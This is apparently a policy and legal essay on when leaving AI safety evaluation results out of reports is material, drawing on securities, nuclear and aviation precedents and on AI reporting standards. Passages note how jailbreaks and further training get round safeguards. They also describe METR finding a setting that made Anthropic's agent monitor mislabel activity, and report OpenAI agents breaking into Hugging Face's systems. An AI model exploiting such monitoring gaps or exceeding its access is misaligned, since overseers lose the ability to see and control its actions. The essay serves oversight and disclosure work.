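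Another way to make "reasonable" more definite is to keep securities law's reasonable investor and apply the existing rules to AI, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They argue that regulators should focus on AI's material effects on business rather than "arbitrary technical thresholds", and that investors currently learn too little about AI risks.

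Their evidence comes from Form 8-K, which American public companies use to announce significant events between their regular reports. The researchers collected 7,856 AI-related filings from 1,741 companies, made between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, the language model GPT-5 nano rated the tone of 66.6% as positive, 18.4% as negative and 15.1% as neutral. Most of the filings were about commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies most often used the form's voluntary catch-all category, which the researchers take as a sign that companies are unsure where AI news belongs or when it is important enough to report.

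These figures cover only what companies chose to announce, so they can't show what companies left out. A two-to-one majority of good news might mean that companies hid their problems, or that the AI boom produced more deals than failures. Establishing concealment would require comparing the filings with what the companies knew at the time. Strauss and colleagues do cite other signs of a gap in disclosure. By one count they cite, securities class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with 12 more by the autumn of 2025. They also cite a study that found companies' annual reports described AI risks in superficial, standard phrases.

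Their main model is a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks, under which a public company must report a material incident within four business days and describe each year how it manages cyber risk. They want the SEC to do the following for AI:

- publish guidance on which AI incidents are material, with examples such as systematic model failures and major outages;
- add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K;
- require a section in each annual report on how the company uses, tests and oversees AI;
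- continue to prosecute false or misleading claims about AI.

They also want Congress to reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act that let large companies stay private. The act raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000, and investors who pool their money in a special vehicle count as one shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the paper appeared, before Anthropic's stock-market filing, so the proposed reports would not have covered either company without this change.

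The proposal would catch few of the omissions that matter most for a release decision. A company would have to file an incident report when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. A test showing that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon has had no such effect yet. The incident item is narrower in this respect than *Basic*, where the merger talks could be material before any merger took place. The annual section would cover how a company tests its systems, but it could appear months after a release. The part of the proposal closest to covering evaluation results is a suggestion that companies review unusual changes in measures such as the rate of harmful outputs to see whether they need to report them.

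### Investors and the public

Whether a result is material depends on who the reasonable decision-maker is. Investors care about danger to the extent that it threatens their money. In *Matrixx*, reports linking Zicam to loss of smell were material because they put the company's leading product at risk. If Zicam had brought in only 1% of sales, investors might have had little reason to care about the same number of injuries.

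The gap widens as the harm grows, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $50 billion releases a model that does $200 billion of damage, other people must bear at least three-quarters of the loss. A reasonable investor who multiplies probability by magnitude would count at most a quarter of the damage, and less if nobody could trace it back to the company. That investor could sensibly regard a test result as minor even if it would alarm a public-health official.

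The best reply is to keep the test but change who the reasonable decision-maker is. *TSC* concerned shareholders because the law it applied protected shareholders. Patent law once used a similar test with a reasonable patent examiner. For a release decision, the reasonable person should be someone responsible for public safety who gives full weight to harm outside the company. *Matrixx* offers some support for this, since the Court first looked at how the FDA and medical experts treat evidence of harm, and then concluded that investors might act on it too.

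The change makes some of the precedents less useful. Courts have decades of practice in judging what matters to investors, and they can roughly check their judgments against share prices. When Matrixx's shares fell by almost a quarter in a day, it was hard to argue that investors did not care. No market price measures how much a test result matters to public safety, so investigators would have to rely on experts, who may disagree.

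### The risk of too much disclosure

In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected "might" in large part because it worried that too low a bar would lead managers who feared being sued to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The wording it chose instead may not prevent this, however. Patent law's reasonable-examiner test had much the same wording, and applicants still over-reported. An AI developer could likewise attach every score from every training run to its system card.

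Supporters of the test can answer that a report with too much in it is easier to correct than one that omits a result. A journalist or a rival laboratory can find an alarming score on page 300, but not one that the developer never published. This answer is weaker inside the company, where the chief executive may have a day to read the report before approving the release. The evaluation team can use the test to decide the order of that report as well as its contents, putting the results that most changed the estimate of danger on the first page and the rest in an appendix.

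Mild penalties for borderline omissions would also give developers less reason to over-report. Regulators could reserve severe penalties for developers that deliberately hid results they knew were important.

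## The view that a result is material if it could have influenced a regulator

American law has a separate test, the capacity-to-influence test, for people who mislead a government agency. A statement or omission is material if it was of a kind that could influence the deciding body, whether or not it did.

The usual definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kungys v. United States* (1988), in which the government tried to strip a man of his citizenship because he had given a false date and place of birth. A concealment or misrepresentation is material if it had "a natural tendency to influence, or was capable of influencing, the decision" of the body that received it, as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 911 Materiality*. In the Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Gaudin* (1995), a criminal case about false statements on federal loan documents, both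 sides accepted this definition and argued only over whether a judge or a jury should apply it. A false statement can be material even if it had no effect. For example, according to the Department of Justice's *1748. Elements Of Perjury*, false testimony is material if it could have interfered with a grand jury's line of inquiry.

Under this test, a result that has no bearing on the decision in front of the agency is immaterial, even if it is embarrassing. In *Kungys*, the Supreme Court found no proof that Kungys's date and place of birth were relevant to his fitness for citizenship, or that the truth would predictably have led officials to facts that were relevant. Courts therefore start by establishing what the person said and what decision the agency was trying to make, as *United States v. Abrahem* (2012) sets out.

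### The fault under North Anna

The closest precedent for an omitted safety result concerns four nuclear reactors that Virginia Electric and Power Company wanted to build at North Anna, Virginia. In February 1970, a local geology professor told the company's resident engineer that the site showed serious faulting, or fractures along which the rock had moved. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the engineer did not appreciate the significance of this or tell his superiors. Digging had exposed a seam of the mineral chlorite that year, but Virginia Places' *Geologic Faults and the North Anna Power Plant* records that the construction company's chief geologist did not class it as a fault.

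At its construction-permit hearings, the company said nothing about suspected faulting, and it did not hand over its geology consultant's reports. In April 1973, about a week after it began its own study of the fault, it stated in a safety report that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected". On 17 May it told the regulator's staff about a chlorite seam, according to a letter in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over nuclear licensing in 1975. That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the regulator to reopen the case.

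Investigators confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In 1974 the regulator concluded that the fault was inactive and let construction continue. An appeals court upheld that conclusion two years later, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1976) described the geological evidence as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The omission had therefore not led the regulator to license a site it should have refused.

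The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined Virginia Electric and Power Company for false statements even though everyone in the case agreed that the company had believed them. The Atomic Energy Act allows the commission to fine a company, or revoke its licence, for a "material false statement". In 1975 a licensing board found twelve such statements and imposed fines of $60,000. The commission reduced this to seven statements and $32,500 in 1976, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the result in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

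The commission counted some omissions as "statements" because it cannot do its job without full information, and it held that the act covers silence on issues of major importance to a licence. The licensing board also treated whatever the company's employees had learned as known to the company, since otherwise the company could avoid responsibility whenever its staff failed to pass bad news upwards.

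The company also argued that nobody had shown that an official relied on its statements or would have acted differently. The board rejected this too, saying that information is material if a member of the regulator's staff "would, or should, consider it in reaching a conclusion", even if the information played no part in the final decision.

The coalition wanted the board to judge materiality as an ordinary reasonable citizen would, rather than as a technical expert. The commission instead asked whether a reasonable member of its own staff "should consider the information in question in doing his job". Because the test is what the staff member should consider, a company cannot excuse an omission by showing that the official on the case was careless or lenient. The recklessness defence, which is a problem for the decisive-difference test, therefore doesn't arise.

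The commission cleared the company of twelve other charges, two of which concerned a consultant's opinion. The Fourth Circuit noted that the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had based it on adequate investigations. By analogy, an AI developer could report its experts' honest view that a hacking test is weak evidence about real attacks, provided they had investigated the question adequately, but it could still be at fault for omitting the test score.

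### What the commission changed in 1987

The commission later split the duty in two. The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires whatever a company gives the regulator to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It also requires the company to volunteer information within two working days, but only if the company itself has identified that information as significant for public health and safety or for national security. The eCFR's *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information* repeats the first requirement in a newer part of the nuclear regulations.

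*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), circulated by the commission's secretary, sets out the commission's reasoning. Companies had complained that a vague duty to volunteer information would make cautious licensees flood the regulator with it. The commission answered that licensees had to report only what they themselves recognised as significant and did not have to predict what the commission would find material.

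This solves one problem, but the duty to volunteer might then never have applied to the professor's warning at North Anna, because the engineer did not see why it mattered. The 1973 sentence denying any fault would still have broken the accuracy rule. A developer under the same rule would have an incentive not to look too closely at a strange score.

The commission's approach to penalties is a better model. Under its draft enforcement policy, an omission is more severe if the full information would probably have led to regulatory action or a different regulatory position, and less severe if it would probably have led only to reconsideration or substantial further inquiry. Whether the missing information would have changed the regulator's decision therefore helps to set the size of the penalty, but doesn't determine whether there was a fault. The commission also reserved the label "material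 false statement" for cases with an element of intent, because most people took it to mean lying.

### What the government does when it finds out

The False Claims Act, which penalises people who bill the government fraudulently, defines materiality in almost the same words as *Kungys*. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court read those words more strictly. According to the law firm Hodgson Russ, a patient died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health facility. An investigation found that unlicensed and unsupervised staff had treated her, in breach of the rules of Medicaid, the public insurance programme that paid for her care. Her parents sued under the act.

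The Supreme Court held that a violation is not material merely because the government calls compliance a condition of payment, or because it could have refused to pay had it known. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. Mann (2016), in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, took the ruling to mean that a falsehood must be serious enough that the government would in fact withhold payment, which is close to the decisive-difference test. A claim can still meet this standard. The appeals court again let the parents' claim go forward when the case returned to it, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016).

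Under *Escobar*, the owner of North Anna would have had a good defence, because the regulator learned of the fault and let construction go on. But paying a bill is close to a yes-or-no decision, while licensing a reactor involves months of inquiry, and news of the fault changed that inquiry by leading the regulator to send people to the site and re-examine the geology. The Environmental Law Reporter argued in 1975 that the regulator needs to assess such information early and independently, whatever it eventually concludes. That is the better view for safety decisions, including decisions about AI. *Escobar* still points to useful evidence, because a regulator that has repeatedly seen a certain kind of result and taken no action cannot easily claim that the next one was vital.

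### Proof and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to much lower speeds. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had an Aircraft Evaluation Group that decided how much training pilots of earlier 737s would need to fly the MAX. Boeing wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator sessions, which would have cost airlines money.

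In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, saw the software, MCAS, operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not tell the group about the change, and its July 2017 training report did not mention MCAS. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

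In January 2021 Boeing settled a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, in an agreement with the Department of Justice worth more than $2.5 billion. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Evaluation Group about the flight-control software MCAS, and that as a result the group's report and US airlines' manuals and training materials left the software out.

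Materiality is easy to establish on these facts, because people who set pilot training should obviously consider when software can take over the controls. It is harder to say whether the group would have required simulator sessions in 2017. The FAA did require them before the plane returned to service, but by then it knew about the crashes. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had described the software's wider range to the FAA officials who judged whether the plane was airworthy. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that the FAA knew, but under *Kungys* the relevant body is the one whose decision is at stake, and the group that decided on training did not know.

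To convict Forkner of wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove much more than materiality. They had to show beyond a reasonable doubt that he had knowingly taken part in a scheme to get money from airlines by deception. Boeing's admissions did not prove his guilt. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, that his message described a simulator that was not working properly, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after less than two hours. Jurors give no reasons, so we can't be sure which part of the case failed, but the dispute at trial was largely about what he knew and intended. Under a rule like the one applied at North Anna, the regulator could have penalised the company without proving knowledge or intent.

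### Who should do the weighing

The best argument for the capacity-to-influence test is that Congress or a parliament gives a regulator the job of weighing the evidence, and a company that filters the evidence first takes over part of that job. The company also has money at stake and may know less than the regulator about what a result means. If three developers each get one puzzling score on an evaluation of pathogen knowledge, each may reasonably dismiss its own as noise, while a regulator that sees all three has reason to investigate. The capacity-to-influence test is also easier to apply than the alternatives, since nobody has to reconstruct what an official would have decided.

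One objection to this view is that almost anything could influence someone. The phrase "capable of influencing" closely resembles the "might" that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*. In practice, decision-makers have set limits. An NRC document describes a case in which a power company, Consumers, had not fully disclosed a dispute with its customer Dow. An appeal board found the dispute immaterial because, by the time of the hearing, Dow had decided to honour its contract for the time being and had told the licensing board so. The NRC's "reasonable staff member" standard also excludes trivia, but it makes the test very similar to the reasonable-decision-maker test, with an official as the decision-maker.

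A deeper problem is that the regulator may not weigh the evidence it receives. In written questions to the NRC's chairman, Senator Gary Hart asked why the regulator's staff had taken from 17 May to 3 August 1973 to give the licensing board an account of the North Anna seam (Hart 1977). According to a Department of Justice memo he quoted, it was "entirely likely" that, without the citizens' group, the regulator would have held no full hearing on the fault or imposed no penalty. Giving a regulator all the evidence helps only if someone there acts on it, which is a good reason to let outsiders see as much of it as safety permits.

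### Applying the test to AI releases

Few authorities decide whether a developer may release an AI model, so there is often no deciding body to which the test can apply. The European Union comes closest to having one, since it can demand information from AI providers and restrict their models. In the United States, the test applies when a developer deliberately gives a federal agency false information about its tests in a matter the agency is handling, because *Gaudin* concerned the general law against false statements to the government. *Escobar* could apply if a developer sold a model to the government while hiding results that failed to meet the terms of the sale. Companies could also adopt the test in their internal rules. An evaluation team would then have to give its safety committee every result that a competent member should consider, whatever the team expected the committee to do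 with it.

Suppose a regulator must approve the model in the example release, and the developer leaves the positive result out of its application. Any competent official should consider a rise in the estimated danger from 10% to about 34%, so the omission is material whatever the official's holding point. The *Escobar* reading could give a different answer. If the regulator had knowingly approved several models at around 34%, the developer would have strong evidence that the result was immaterial. A new regulator would have no such record, so there would be little evidence either way.

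The capacity-to-influence test differs most from the reasonable-decision-maker test when evidence is weak. For example, a poor test might come back positive for 20% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones. If a model was thought 10% likely to be dangerous, a positive result would raise that estimate only to 11%, which few reasonable people would call important. The result could still change the decision of an official who was almost undecided, so it is arguably material under the literal wording of *Kungys*.

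If the developer gave the regulator every result but left one out of the public system card, the omission would not be material under this test, however alarming the result, because the public does not decide whether the model is released.

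## Fixed reporting lists or the developer's own judgement

The decisive-difference, reasonable-decision-maker and capacity-to-influence tests share the drawback that someone has to look back at a missing result and judge how much it mattered. Two opposed views avoid that judgement. Under a list rule, a regulator or standard-setter names in advance the results that developers must report, and leaving one out is a fault even if nobody would have cared about it. On the other view, developers decide in good faith what to report, and an omission is a fault only if the developer was dishonest.

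### Why a developer should not judge its own omissions

The person who decides whether a score is worth reporting usually works for the company that wants to release the model. Even an honest employee can find reasons to distrust an awkward score a week before launch. With a fixed list, staff know what they must report before they see any results, and an outsider can check the report against the list without working out what a chief executive would have done.

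McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list for AI in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and justify it partly by the conduct of companies in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Merck, they say, purposely obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to heart risks. A rule that let either company decide what was important enough to report would have failed.

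In the example release, whether the developer is at fault depends on whether the further test is on the list. If it is, the developer is at fault for omitting the positive result, whatever the decision-maker's holding point, and would be equally at fault for omitting a negative one. The developer breaks no rule by omitting an unlisted test, however much its result raises the estimated danger. People still have to argue about which results are important, but they do so while drafting the list, before they know whose reputation their decision will hurt.

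### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) says developers should report results both for a version of the model that refuses nothing and for the protected version that users get. Attackers can get round safeguards by wording a prompt cleverly (a jailbreak), by training the model further through a service that some companies sell, or by stealing its weights. Tests of the protected version give only a lower bound on the possible harm, because people keep inventing jailbreaks.

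Either set of results can mislead without the other. If a developer reports only that its model reliably refuses dangerous requests, outsiders can't tell whether the unprotected version has dangerous abilities. Publishing the weights would probably be safe if it doesn't, but clearly unsafe if it does, and then even an online service would need strict security. If the developer reports only that the unprotected version is dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether the developer can safely offer the model online, because that depends on refusal rates they haven't seen. In both cases the missing results could change the release decision, so omitting them could be material even under the decisive-difference test.

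Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' reports in early 2025 and praised only OpenAI's report on o1, which compared the model with and without its safeguards in detail. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but it didn't say how often these still refused and reported nothing on the protected models. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model and gave no refusal rates, even though customers could train the model further on any data, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. Meta published one sentence about the chemical and biological risks of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation. Outside testers did little to provide the missing results because they mostly worked with protected models.

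The researchers then tested four leading models of the time. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost always answered. To measure the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a would-be weapon maker might send, and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe.

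| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered | If 60% is the highest acceptable knowledge score | If 80% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen safeguards before any release | Release, but improve safeguards for later models |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Release online and protect the weights | Release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with open weights | Release |
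| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with open weights | Release |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, so a reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated them alike. Yet GPT-4o answered several times as many dangerous requests. With 39 questions, chance would typically move a rate of 50% by about eight percentage points, so the gap is too large to be noise. The release recommendations are much less reliable because they depend on a 60% threshold, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, calls arbitrary. Raising the threshold to 80% changes GPT-4o from a model that should not ship to one that can. The experiment shows that leaving out half the results can mislead readers, but it does not establish how dangerous any of these models was.

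Some people object that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so one that shows its model cannot do anything dangerous need not also prove that the model would refuse dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards would hold for a more capable successor. That is a good reason to publish them, but it concerns the next release. If a model truly lacks dangerous abilities, a missing refusal rate is a fault under the list rule but probably immaterial under every other test.

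### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. Many concern basic facts such as the number of questions, the method of grading and the scores of human experts. Others bear directly on omissions. The developer should report:

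- which version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were active;
- results under other test conditions, or a statement that it tried none;
- how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release;
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant;
- which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered them beforehand.

The last item could settle many disputes under the decisive-difference test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells two government institutes, before testing, that it will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. If the developer later omitted the result that met a third condition, it would be clear that this result would have changed the risk level.

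STREAM gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. It treats a report as detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if the report fully satisfies every criterion that applies. A perfect score does not measure safety, because STREAM covers the quality of the reporting and not of the tests. Most of the criteria apply to tests that a report already presents, so a developer that leaves out a whole test loses few points. To earn full marks on one criterion, the developer must briefly describe any other important evidence behind its conclusion, but it decides what is important. A stricter list could require one line for every dangerous-capability evaluation the developer ran, including those whose results it withheld.

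Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Quality also varied within a single report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report met no more than five for any test.

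Some of the missing details would have changed how readers understood the scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published research, the model beat the experts on three of six tests, and on the other three the gap was small enough to be chance. The comparison is rough for one test because the humans took a harder version. Still, the omitted comparison was probably more useful for judging the danger than the scores alone.

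The study is limited because all three researchers helped to write STREAM and because they chose some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Other companies probably did worse. Two of the researchers usually graded each test separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies' safety teams to object. They still found that applying the criteria "unavoidably required some subjective judgement", so a list reduces disagreement about omissions without eliminating it.

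### Proposals from 2026

A list written for system cards misses decisions that companies make before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list for models that developers use in their own research and operations. It covers what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. A developer would report, for example, how long its models work without human steering and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would also publish scores on tests of AI-research ability after each major update, or every 90 days if sooner.

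The researchers accept that such disclosures could reveal business strategy or help someone evade the safeguards. They propose publishing summaries, delaying some details, and sending the most sensitive ones to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that outsiders may still dislike what they learn, but sparing a developer embarrassment is a poor reason to remove items from a reporting list.

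Other work concerns what developers should write down before a test. Gekker and colleagues would start with the decision an evaluation serves and design the evaluation to inform it. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and included a test's goals and advance registration of its design in their reporting framework. Their software assembles a standard record for each result from published sources, but leaves these advance commitments to separate registration systems. They worried that few evaluators would fill in more forms by hand, as had happened with earlier documentation schemes.

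They also used the software to audit more than 100,000 published results, most of them from general tests of ability. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Missing information is so common that a gap in a system card is weak evidence that the developer was hiding something. The audit also suggests that a voluntary list will have little effect unless someone checks compliance.

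### Where the list draws its lines

Any list has to specify which results count, and a badly placed cut-off can hide an important result even when the developer follows the list. Suppose a list covers all results from the first three weeks of testing. A model attempts 20 hacking tasks a week and completes 4, then 5, then 6 as the testers learn how to get more out of it. In the fourth week, before release, it completes 9. The developer correctly reports 15 successes in 60 attempts, or 25%. Including the fourth week would raise the overall rate to 30% and show readers that the model completed 45% of its tasks in the latest week.

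The developer can truthfully say that the missing results fell after the cut-off. But if it chose the cut-off after seeing the fourth week's results, it is using the list as an excuse for concealment. The reader is just as badly informed if someone else set the date months earlier, even though the developer has then acted honestly. A sounder rule would count results up to the release decision and apply the same cut-off to reassuring and alarming tests. It would also require the developer to add later results that supported the opposite conclusion.

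The choice of test format can have the same effect. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the earlier o1 on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, as Reed and colleagues point out, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and it could not have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published. But if a list had required only "the score on the virology test", OpenAI could have met it with a result that showed no progress from o1 to o3.

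### The case for trusting the developer

Supporters of good-faith judgement think that no list can anticipate which details will be harmful to publish. A full account of a test on biological weapons might describe critical steps in making one, or little-known facts about a particular pathogen. An exact description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Even STREAM acknowledges this problem, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the need to weigh such dangers before publishing. It also quotes Anthropic's promise to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". OpenAI's framework likewise allows the company to redact or summarise.

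Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The methods that bring out a model's best performance in a safety test may also make it a better product. Competitors would also learn about a company's plans from figures on how it divides its computing power.

Defenders of judgement also argue that a score from a badly designed evaluation may frighten people for no reason, and that a developer that knows the flaws may honestly prefer to leave it out. This is their weakest argument, because the developer can publish the score and explain the flaws. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about merger talks. Poor tests also produce reassuring scores, and a developer that drops only the alarming ones is not acting in good faith.

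Their argument about liability is stronger. If the law penalises false or misleading statements but not silence, each extra sentence in a system card is one more thing the developer can be sued over, so developers will tend to say too little. A company that writes a single vague sentence, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, gives its critics little to attack. Patent applicants faced the opposite incentive and over-reported, as AI developers would tend to do if the law punished only omissions. A short compulsory list reduces both problems, because developers can't safely omit a listed result and don't need to pad the report with unlisted ones.

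Good faith is also hard to disprove. Suppose the evaluation team in the example release left out the positive result because it sincerely thought the test was unreliable. Under a good-faith standard, the team would not be at fault, even though the result more than tripled the estimated danger. The company would have more protection from blame if its staff were less curious about strange scores. The American nuclear regulator's 1987 rule on volunteering information has the same weakness.

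The arguments about attackers and trade secrets are good reasons to keep particular details from the public. They do not justify hiding the fact that a test took place, or keeping its result from the company's own chief executive or a regulator that can store it securely. STREAM, for instance, requires a sample question from each test but lets the developer black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps, so readers can still see how difficult the task was.

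### Showing everything to outside assessors

Danger and secrecy are reasons to limit who reads a result, so both sides can accept showing everything to a few trusted outsiders and less to the public. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies give full results to government AI institutes, which would write public summaries. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for withholding a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent party that vouches for it in the report.

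*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk staff. They could inspect its systems, read records of its tests and release decisions, and question employees. By comparing the internal records with the system card, they would have a good chance of spotting a test that the company ran but did not mention.

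Early trials suggest this kind of access is valuable. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have spotted the flaw. METR also found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

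Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad, a limit that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed. The assessors would control the text and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. People who had seen the evidence and did not profit from the release would therefore judge whether an omission mattered.

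Practice has fallen short of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They planned two days on site but needed six. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. A broader METR report on several companies omits some context without marking where.

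Companies might also want an exit clause, which would let them stop publication after learning what the assessors had found. Charnock and colleagues note that such a clause could persuade more companies to take part, but would also let them suppress bad news. The public might learn only that an assessment had taken place, and could wrongly assume that it had found no problems. Companies should not have this option, because it lets the party with the most to hide decide what to disclose after seeing the results.

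Assessors who depend on a company for future work, or grow friendly with its staff, may soften their findings. One remedy, used in American banking, is to make some senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Rotating assessors would also help, but few organisations can do this work, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Assessments are also voluntary, so a company can invite outsiders when it expects a good report. A company that refuses avoids the embarrassment of a bad report and the risk that a court will order the assessors to hand over their notes.

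The scope of the assessments may be the most serious limitation for release decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover, at minimum, how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. This minimum does not include the tests of biological and cyber abilities that many release decisions depend on, although they want assessments to expand later. An assessor who covered only the minimum might never see the positive result in the example release. With a wider remit, the assessor could find it and, if the developer redacted it, tell the public that something material was missing. A regulator would then know to ask for the result, even though readers would not know what it was.

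## When a developer has a duty to disclose a result

Omitting an important result is not always illegal. Whether the result was material matters legally only if the developer had a duty to disclose it. That duty arises when a rule requires the information, or when the developer has already made a statement that needs correcting in light of the result.

Suppose the developer in the example release publishes nothing about the danger. The law seldom punishes such pure silence, however alarming the hidden result. Suppose instead that the developer writes in its system card, "Based on the tests described here, we estimate a 10% chance of serious danger." The sentence is true, but the developer has another result that raises the chance to about 34%. This makes the sentence a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, and many laws treat half-truths like lies. If a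 law required the card to report every dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer would break that law by omitting the result, even if it made no claim about the danger.

A developer can publish a system card and still disclose almost nothing if the card is vague. Omitting one score can make a numerical estimate seriously misleading, but it hardly affects a sentence such as "we take safety seriously". A rule that only bans half-truths therefore encourages developers to say little.

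### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report includes routine details, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

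The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
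- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A test showing that a model makes human hackers much more effective might fall outside this definition, because people would be directing the attack. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers that danger, so it is broader than the law in this respect.

SB 53 requires summaries of the "results" but doesn't say whether that means each test score or only the overall conclusion. A developer that ran forty tests could argue that a one-sentence conclusion is enough. The better reading is that the summary must include the main findings, since the legislature said it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the act has no rule about what a summary may omit, so someone still has to judge which results are important, even though the act looks like a simple list of required disclosures.

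The developer also largely decides which assessments it must report, because the report must cover those carried out under its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, but the developer chooses the tests. In the example release, the developer must include the further test's result in the summary if the framework called for the test, but could leave it out of the transparency report if a research team ran the test out of curiosity. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

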